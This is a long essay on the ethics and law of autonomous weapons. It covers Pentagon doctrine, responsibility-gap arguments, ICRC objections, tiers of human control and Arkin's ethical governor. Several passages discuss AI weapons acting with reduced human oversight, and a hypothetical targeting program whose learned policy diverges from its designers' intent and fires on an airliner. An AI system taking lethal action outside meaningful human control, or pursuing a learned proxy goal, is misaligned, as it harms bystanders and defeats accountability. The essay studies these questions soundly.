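In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what US forces fire at. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and described it in a report carried by NDTV. Its drafters write that a person currently initiates actions, and they envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They add that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

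Elsewhere, the doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of force in the area under their command, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

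When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present systems, while the drafters were describing a possible future. But if AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, the commander is in charge mainly by having set the objective beforehand.

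The assurance also depends on what counts as AI. CNAS describes the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which have had automatic modes since the 1980s and can select and engage targets under supervision. The official's statement is easier to accept if these modes fall outside "AI technologies". Tan had warned in July that the push to put AI into weapons was exposing a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

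Speed gives armies a reason to make decisions in advance, but it does not ensure that those decisions will be good. The case for deciding in advance would be stronger if decisions made during combat were worse than people suppose. Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that confidence in human intuition is a poor reason to keep people in control of lethal decisions.

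Gerras and Hill concede that expert intuition can be very good. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters quickly match a fire to ones they remember and choose a workable response. But another psychologist, Paul Meehl, found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat the predictions of clinical experts. Gerras and Hill reconcile these findings with Daniel Kahneman's three conditions for developing reliable intuition: regular surroundings, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom meets any of these conditions, and people who make bad decisions may die before they can learn from them.

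CNAS adds that in Afghanistan, misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and that people made most of the misidentifications. This leaves much room for improvement, but it doesn't show that machines would have done better, since people were presumably doing most of the identifying.

Gerras and Hill weaken the case for a last-second human decision more than they strengthen the case for an early one. The officer who writes a directive also needs practice and feedback, which a simulation can provide only about a simulated enemy. Gerras and Hill want the United States to invest in AI that can itself make high-stakes decisions under uncertainty, and they do not defend advance directives. They present the superiority of human intuition as a theory to test and allow that it may survive in some form.

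### Situations nobody foresaw

A directive covers only the situations that its writers thought of. Devitt acknowledges this problem and supplies much of the evidence for it. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but extensive evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover the possible combinations of illness and treatment.

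In war, too, objectives set in advance may not fit what happens, and an enemy can make this problem worse. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Devitt also describes a classifier that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Planners can also forget to specify what a system should do when it isn't fighting. Suppose an unmanned vessel passes a stranded boat carrying its own country's citizens. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, but the commander would be responsible for leaving them there, as well as for any attack.

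Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine in ways they cannot restrict an illness. A directive could authorise a few functions for which planners can foresee acceptable behaviour. CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, comes close to this ideal. As CNAS describes it, the mine sat anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at any it detected. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the water, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Most of the hard cases did not arise in this setting, so the designers did not have to plan for them.

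The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was harder to restrict. The US military developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially over a larger area or a longer mission. CNAS offers this as evidence of American caution. The case also suggests a limit on objectives set in advance, because the commander's knowledge of what else might match the weapon's fixed description of a launcher got worse during the flight.

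One response is a time limit. Directive 3000.09, as quoted by CNAS, requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further human input. This requirement is closer to a lapse rule than anything in Devitt's proposal. To ask for input, LOCAAS would have needed a data link, which would have raised its cost and given the enemy something to attack.

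Hepworth and colleagues would deal with unforeseen situations by giving the machine a purpose to reason from. They do not expect to predict everything it will do, so they would have designers shape its constraints and preferences to resemble the legal, ethical and military considerations that guide the commander. This fills the gaps in a directive but leaves the software to determine what the commander would have wanted. Faulty preferences can also go unnoticed. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, while the soldiers assume it has grown fond of the sergeant. No order would mention this habit, because nobody knew the vehicle had it.

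### Who shares the result

Many people usually help set an objective in advance, and each person's share of the responsibility could become too small to matter. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) answers this concern with an account of joint action, in which each person does a part to achieve a shared end and depends on the others to achieve it. Suppose a soldier reports a man laying a roadside bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. On Miller's account, each person is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

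Responsibility of this kind is not divided among the members of a group. If ten people jointly kill someone by mistake, each is responsible, together with the other nine, for the whole killing rather than a tenth of it. Punishment can still vary with each person's contribution, and Miller would usually punish commanders more than their subordinates. People who failed to stop or report the wrongdoing may also be liable, and so may the unit as a whole. If existing rules leave a gap, an armed force can redesign its roles so that somebody has the relevant duty beforehand.

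Miller extends this responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew a weapon was unpredictable, and to commanders and politicians who deployed it when they knew or should have known this. Miller therefore doubts that learning weapons create a moral responsibility gap, a situation where it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The account fits the drone crew better than it fits people further from the attack. An annotator who, years earlier, mislabelled a climbing airliner for the imaginary ship did not obviously share the crew's aim of shooting down that track. The reply to dilution of responsibility is therefore strongest for the people closest to the attack, who may have had the least to do with setting the objective.

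Hepworth and colleagues claim more broadly that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make a series of decisions before any deployment. They want accountability to rest with the military unit. But every decision in the chain could be blameless, and blaming a unit does not settle which of its members should be held accountable. Devitt also considers shared responsibility, along with Australian proposals to make companies liable for crashes caused by automated driving software, but concludes that war is different and that its legitimacy requires tying actions to specific people.

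Miller would also prohibit some weapons that the others would allow. Miller reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons that nobody can override after activation, a narrower definition than the American one, and would ban all lethal weapons of that kind. Miller would also ban nuclear-armed autonomous weapons and thinks police should not use autonomous weapons in orderly societies at peace. Miller thinks armies should have a person approve each attack if the weapon works well enough that way.

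In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) accepts supervised weapons under restrictive conditions. The main example is a warship under attack from a squadron of piloted aircraft, with no civilians present. The crew cannot judge each aircraft separately, but they can decide whether to let the automatic defence begin and can stop it at any time, so they are responsible if they fail to stop it when they should. Even a weapon that learns may be acceptable if it does not learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates away from civilians for a sufficiently important purpose.

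Miller therefore supports only part of the view. Devitt's directives are meant for periods when nobody can intervene, and CNAS treats supervision as optional. CAPTOR, perhaps the best case for setting objectives in advance, seems to fail Miller's test, since nobody could call the mine off once it was active. But an override can be nearly useless. Miller discusses a lone attacker carrying a massively destructive bomb towards a city, where the crew could physically stop the automatic defence but would have no time for an informed judgment about whether to. Miller thinks using the weapon could still be justified, with responsibility falling on the commanders who decided to deploy it, so here too the important human decision was made in advance.

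### When a signature is a formality

A commander might sign a directive without really deciding anything. Devitt worries that ethical decisions could become a box-ticking ritual, and again draws on medicine. An advance care directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts than if it followed a single talk, and misleading or insufficient information can undermine its validity. Similarly, Devitt argues, a commander who was given partial information to suit someone's agenda did not choose freely enough to be morally responsible. The signature would then fail to establish the commander's responsibility, which was its purpose.

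Devitt's safeguards are mostly about preparation. Commanders would spend many hours in simulations, and states could test the commanders' memory, decision-making and reasoning about probabilities. Courage in the face of danger, which Clausewitz prized, would matter less in this job than patience with detail and a willingness to consult specialists. Devitt answers the complaint that such an officer risks nothing by signing, arguing that a commander who is truly responsible for a weapon risks moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused unintended harm.

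Routine could weaken these safeguards. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents and test results. That would save time but also make it easy to reuse the last mission's directive with little thought about what had changed. Devitt leaves each state to decide how much training its commanders need, and the states most worried about speed would have the strongest reason to require little.

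## The view that learning weapons leave nobody fairly responsible

A commander who signs for a weapon accepts responsibility for it, but it may still be unfair to blame the commander for what it does. Some philosophers think this unfairness is unavoidable once weapons learn their behaviour from experience. They argue that neither the makers nor the commander can then predict or control every attack, and that it makes little sense to blame a machine. On this view, a wrongful killing would leave a responsibility gap, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for it.

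### Machines that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from two conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. The person must know the relevant facts about the action (the knowledge condition) and be able to decide freely what to do in light of them (the control condition).

The owner of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result by switching it on. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

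Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. Suppose a Mars rover photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses the record to steer. One day it drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. The general argument has four steps:

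1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully check.
3. Nobody can supervise such a machine properly if it works too fast or has better information than its supervisor.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the things it does.

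Matthias expects society to keep using these machines anyway, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

Step 2 is less convincing for a weapon that stops learning before deployment. The program on the imaginary ship is like this, so engineers could test the same policy for months. But they could not read its behaviour off the neural network, as Matthias points out, and would have to infer it from test cases. A good average, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, also does not settle who is responsible for the one that fails.

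Two of Matthias's examples are about objectives. A robot dog that adapts its walk to improve its overall performance learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and it runs into a child. A program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images rarely misses a cancer but raises many false alarms, because its programmer thought a false alarm was the less dangerous mistake. Matthias does not hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand. But the programmer chose that trade-off, so it seems more accurate to say that the programmer is responsible for the choice and has a good defence of it.

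### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known application of the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has identified the soldiers and interpreted its orders correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

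Sparrow's moral premise is that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies "like vermin", and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow accepts that war will always involve some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

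The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the buyers accepted the risk. And the more a weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will go astray and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks a commander may be responsible in the same way for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it.

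Sparrow thinks that a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not fully control but are too immature to take full responsibility for them. An army could declare the commander responsible for the weapon, but it would risk punishing officers for things they could not control. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the idea behind this argument incoherent, because it assumes that weapons can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. The comparison with children partly answers this objection, since children seem to do this.

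### Between the reward and the target

Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a stronger sense than the American directive does. For him, a fully autonomous agent acts on ends it has in some sense chosen for itself. He thought the weapons of 2007 fell well short of this and raised much the same questions as other long-range weapons.

The imaginary ship also falls short of it, but can still cause a death that is hard to blame on anyone. Suppose airliners kept to their usual routes in every simulated raid, and the program that assigns interceptors learned to recognise them mainly by their position. When a storm diverts a real flight, the program fires at it.

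The engineers wrote the reward, including the penalty of 10 for shooting at a civilian aircraft, but training produced the policy. The captain chose the mission's sector and hours but not this target, and had never heard of the simulated routes. Nobody knew what the program would do, so Matthias's argument applies. Sparrow's bomber is a poor comparison, however, because the ship's program has no purpose of its own and has only learned a bad way of pursuing the one that people gave it.

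### How much risk is tolerable

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller think it obvious that Kony and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who is nearly competent is negligent, like giving a learner driver the car keys and walking away. This is a good reply when the people deploying a weapon know that it is only nearly competent, but it is weaker if careful tests suggested that the weapon was ready.

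Simpson and Müller accept that a narrower gap remains, and illustrate it with a bridge. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons and the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame. If the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it stronger was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

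For weapons, public authorities would have to set this level, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it assumes. Each would be to blame for failing to do their part. If they all succeed, and the level allows the weapon to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for the non-combatant's death, though it is still a tragedy.

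Simpson and Müller would allow this only if the weapon endangers enemy civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as the technology permits. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough, because they do not think that protecting many people justifies endangering a few. They illustrate this with 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
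|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Concentrated risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Concentrating the risk saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it leaves a million people in five times as much danger as before. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could reduce risk unequally in this way, by removing it for one side's soldiers and lowering it for the other side's civilians.

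That depends on which civilians the weapon mistakes for targets. One of Simpson and Müller's examples is a weapon that attacks pick-up trucks with mounted guns. A farmer who carries a pump on a pick-up might be in more danger from it than from human soldiers, even if civilians in general are safer. The weapon would then concentrate risk on such farmers, and an average error rate would hide this. The comparison also assumes that the same operation would take place with or without the weapon, yet Simpson and Müller concede that these weapons may make governments too willing to go to war.

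In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that requiring the lowest technically feasible risk may leave engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also doubt that people can define reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. The acceptable level of risk is a trade-off between aims, so whoever sets it sets part of the weapon's objective.

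### Blame for taking the risk

Even if nobody could predict a particular attack, the commander may have known that the weapon was unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained commander who knowingly deploys such a weapon can deserve blame if it kills innocent people. Similarly, drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but they are responsible because they chose to drink.

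On this reply, the commander is guilty of taking an unreasonable risk, not of deciding to kill the people who died. Sparrow might say that this is not enough, because we owe it to the surrendering soldiers to hold someone responsible for the decision to kill them. But nobody decides to kill the particular people hit by a stray artillery shell, and Sparrow accepts that the officer who ordered the fire can be held responsible for their deaths.

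The reply is weaker when the risk was reasonable, because a commander who relied on sound tests and took sensible precautions may have done nothing wrong. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, and Miller's account of joint action allows several people to share responsibility for the same death. Both accounts help to assign blame only if someone has acted badly.

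### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions, called tracking and tracing, that a weapon must meet to remain under human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of children is a reason not to fire, the weapon should hold fire in a wide range of settings where children are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The ship's program would fail in the same way if it recognised airliners by their usual routes.

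*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone may mean well, but there is a gap because no single person meets the condition. On the imaginary ship, the engineers who know about the simulated raids and the captain who answers for the shot could easily be in this position.

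Neither condition guarantees a good objective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under human control and the commander is guilty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and give designers a matching duty to make such checks possible. Tracing therefore does not excuse a captain for failing to learn how the weapon works. It is less clear how detailed the user's understanding must be. An engineer might know the program's error rate and how it was trained without suspecting that it relies on air routes.

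### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who think Matthias and Sparrow focus too much on blame, distinguish four responsibility gaps and argue that machines that do not learn can also contribute to them. The examples here apply their categories to the imaginary ship.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved in the shot has a reasonable excuse |
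| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The captain cannot explain why the program fired |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public body | The navy cannot tell an inquiry how a contractor's program works |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers assume that civilian safety is the navy's concern |

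Closing one gap may leave the others open. Compensating the passengers' families would not explain why the program fired. If analysts could explain the shot after months of work, their explanation would help an inquiry, but it would not show that the captain could have foreseen the shot. If the engineers had recorded why they set the penalty at 10, they could answer questions about it even if nobody deserved blame for the shot.

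### Blame for the nearest operator

After real accidents, people often find someone to blame, though not always the right person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, though, the operator protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading instruments led the operators to shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters, but early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. All 228 people on board died. American reports emphasised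 the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

The pattern has exceptions. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not see the fault, and the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiry.

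These are case studies of how people perceived blame, so they do not show how often it falls on the wrong person. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 did make mistakes. Still, the officer who watches the ship's automatic defence is in a similar position, because someone with less than a minute to stop a wrongful shot may have little real control over it but would be an obvious person to blame.

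Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines have had mixed results. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies, which were not specifically about weapons. In the first two, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. In the third, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If this holds for weapons, a news report that dwells on a rule an officer broke could draw blame away from the machine.

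Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, found a different pattern in three experiments. Participants blamed a machine more for an accident if it was described as an autonomous robot. When a military robot killed a civilian, they blamed the robot more if it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the people responsible for its safe operation about equally in either case. Both papers measure whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

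### If people chose the objective

Sparrow's strongest argument concerns a weapon that acts on its own ends. A weapon that pursues an objective people chose is not fully autonomous in Sparrow's sense, and the comparison with artillery becomes much more convincing. Simpson and Müller suggest a similar dividing line, conjecturing that when programmers have fixed a machine's ends, the only responsibility gap left is for tolerable malfunctions.

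That gap would cover deaths that occur even though people chose a defensible objective, tested the weapon properly and used it within its limits. Those people would still have to answer for the objective and its trade-offs. An inquiry could ask the engineers why they set the penalty at 10 instead of 100, even if nobody could have foreseen the shot at the airliner.

The responsibility gap could be wider if the weapon learned something other than what people chose. Records might prove that the engineers chose the reward, but not that the trained policy pursues what they wanted. Matthias's argument still has force because it depends on what people can predict, not on whether the weapon has ends of its own. Whether anyone deserves blame then depends largely on whether reasonable testing would have revealed the difference. In the airliner case, someone should have run a few simulated raids with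 diverted flights, which would probably have revealed it.

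## The view that some targeting judgments cannot be written in advance

Testing can expose a flaw like the ship's reliance on air routes, but it only compares a weapon's behavior with what people have already decided they want. Some critics think people can't make that decision in advance for certain attacks, because the facts that matter may not exist until minutes before the weapon fires.

The best-known holder of this view is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), widely regarded as the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates objections based on the limits of technology from objections that would remain however good the technology became. Two arguments belong mainly to the first group: that proportionality depends on a context nobody foresaw, and that people's legal status can change after a weapon is released.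 The second group includes the argument from dignity, which is that killing people because they match a profile is wrong even if the profile is accurate.

### Weighing advantage against harm

The rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit. Military advantage also depends on much more than the target. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow writes that an attacker would have to consider, among other things, the purpose of the attack, other ways to achieve it, the weapons at hand, and the chance of another opportunity later. A tank guarding an empty depot and an identical tank about to enter a town may look the same to a sensor, but destroying the second could justify much more risk to bystanders.

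In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgments without human-level general intelligence. That objection is weaker now, because the language-model agents that Davidovic describes could, for example, weigh a drone's video against a patrol's report. But an agent that assessed military advantage during an attack would be making its own judgment, not applying one that a person had written down. If it did this well, it would answer Sparrow's technical doubt, but people would still have to decide whether to let it make such judgments.

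ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* notes the common reply that commanders make the proportionality judgment when they choose which kind of autonomous weapon to use and when. The reply is most convincing where there is little to foresee. Sparrow accepts that in the air, underwater, or in an area that civilians have had time to leave, a commander might be able to guarantee that destroying any military object present would be justified. But in a busy town, the commander would have to approve attacks without knowing where they would happen or who would be nearby.

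### When people's status changes

Soldiers gain legal protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, pointed out in an AFP interview carried by Head Topics (*Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*) that this can happen between a weapon's activation and its attack. In 2021 Maurer, then the ICRC's president, asked in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play* how a weapon would spare injured soldiers if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight.

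It can be difficult to recognise when an enemy is no longer a threat. A badly wounded soldier who has lost contact with comrades may have had no chance to surrender, and may look much like someone lying in ambush. Sparrow adds the case of a warship so badly damaged that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. The ship is no longer a threat, but its radar profile may be unchanged. Armies could agree on an electronic surrender beacon, but it would help only those able to switch it on. Because these cases involve combatants, keeping a weapon far from civilians does not remove the problem.

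The problem grows the longer a weapon operates. The ICRC contrasts a flight of ten minutes with a weapon that circles for two days. In Ukraine, evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, so the wounded may stay in a search area for as long as the weapon does. Attacking an object can also become more dangerous for people nearby. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) warns that the enemy could move a radar next to a school or hospital in that time.

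Older weapons have this problem too. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz points out that since the 1980s pilots have fired radar-seeking missiles that nobody supervises after launch, even though the radar might be on top of a school. An artillery shell can also land on someone who has just raised their hands. The argument from changing status therefore applies to older weapons to some degree, but it is strongest against weapons that search a wide area for a long time.

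### A wounded soldier in the vehicle

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to circle over a road for two hours and attack one type of armoured carrier. After 70 minutes, the software identifies a carrier with a probability of 0.97. As the weapon turns to attack, two soldiers carry a wounded comrade up the carrier's ramp and the door closes.

The carrier still matches the profile. The probability of 0.97 refers only to the type of vehicle, so it does not change when the wounded soldier goes inside. With the earlier benefit of 10 and harm of 90, the probability is still above the threshold of 0.90, so the weapon attacks.

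The rule's writers could subtract a penalty for the soldier's death from the expected value of attacking, which is otherwise 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 90 = 7. If they set the penalty at 35, the weapon should hold fire whenever the chance that the soldier is inside exceeds 7/35, or 0.2. But suppose the carrier is about to shell a village and stopping it is worth 100. The expected value is then 94.3 before the penalty, and the weapon attacks even if the soldier is certainly inside. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing the value of the particular attack at that moment. The rule's writers might also think that the wounded should be protected by a prohibition, which no benefit could outweigh, instead of a penalty.

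A rule written beforehand would need at least:

- a way to tell a casualty from a crate or a tired soldier, from above and perhaps at night
- a record of the casualty after the door closes
- a test of whether the carrier is still fighting or only evacuating the wounded
- an up-to-date estimate of the value of attacking now and of waiting
- instructions for cases where the sensors did not see the ramp
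- a response to an enemy who learns the rule and stages a casualty at every vehicle

Even if people wrote an exception for each of these cases, the driver might climb out with raised hands, or villagers might gather round the carrier, and the rule would need more exceptions.

A much shorter rule is to hold fire whenever anyone approaches the vehicle. This would spare the wounded soldier but also let many lawful targets escape, so an army might reject it. The difficulty is writing a rule that is both humane and militarily useful. Adding a person does not always help, because someone who starts watching the video after the door closes has no more information than the weapon does.

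### What the person is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, want a person involved to catch errors that the machine misses, to give courts someone they can hold criminally responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes any decision affecting people's lives. They therefore reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning an attack. They think control at the planning stage may work for known, fixed targets but not for targets that appear later.

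They would match the degree of control to the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. The two strictest levels would apply unless states had agreed on an exception.

| Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | By agreement, for planned attacks on known targets, or for attacks on people and crewed vehicles where no civilians are present |
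| Software selects and attacks while a person can veto | By agreement, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects |
| Software selects and attacks alone | Nowhere, unless limits on time and area are so tight that the choice of target is clearly the operator's |

These rules are also written in advance, but they specify when a person must judge and leave the conclusion to that person. For the armoured carrier, they would require someone to approve the attack even in an empty desert, so that the person could check for the wounded.

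Britain's air force made a similar choice with Brimstone, a missile that could search for targets inside an area its operator defined. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

### Killed for matching a profile

In August 2026, Maurer's successor Mirjana Spoljaric and the UN secretary-general jointly called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line" (The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). An ICRC blog post that December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

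The objection is partly about how such a weapon selects its victims. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) describes a target profile as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". If the weapon kills a soldier because a sensor reading matched its target profile, investigators can explain what caused the attack, but the ICRC's 2018 report argues that they may not be able to give a reason for killing this soldier in these circumstances. A human attacker could have spared the soldier even though the attack was lawful, whereas the weapon fires whenever its conditions are met.

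Sparrow looks for a deeper basis in the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war people must treat their enemies as persons. An attacker shows this respect by asking whether someone is a combatant, and so whether that person has a right not to be attacked. Nobody seems to ask this question when a machine chooses the target.

Sparrow then raises a serious objection to this argument. The weapon may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between its victims and the officer who released it. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller disputes that autonomous weapons make decisions. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), part of an exchange with Heller, argues that these weapons deserve scrutiny anyway because they change what human decision-makers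 do. That seems right, but it does not show that the change is disrespectful.

Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no pain, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the person's humanity. If most people see killing by robot the same way, an officer who releases the robot disrespects its victims. Sparrow admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is still strong enough to justify a ban.

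Opinion polls give this argument some support. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries in which 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. In another survey, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one. But opposition in the first survey ranged from 31% in India to 69% in Russia. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) cites polling by Horowitz in which Americans became much more willing to use such weapons to protect their own forces, and a convention that weakens in that situation gives enemy soldiers little protection.

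Elke Schwarz relies less on opinion in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean a relationship in which those who use force answer to the people it affects and regard them as human beings, not data points. On this account, making a weapon comply with the law would not be enough, because a lawful act can still be unethical. Much ordinary long-range warfare might also fail this standard.

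### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, tried to write the rules down. In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons and checks every lethal action the software proposes.

The governor stores each rule with a plain description, its legal or military origin, and a logical formula. One rule, for example, forbids an attack if the software has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without permission from two people. The rules of engagement go into a short-term store for each mission. The check then has four steps:

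1. The software turns sensor readings and other intelligence into statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
2. The governor compares these with its prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires an attack. If there is none, it also blocks the attack, so a lawful target is not enough.
4. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least surrounding damage. If the damage would still be too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it does not fire.

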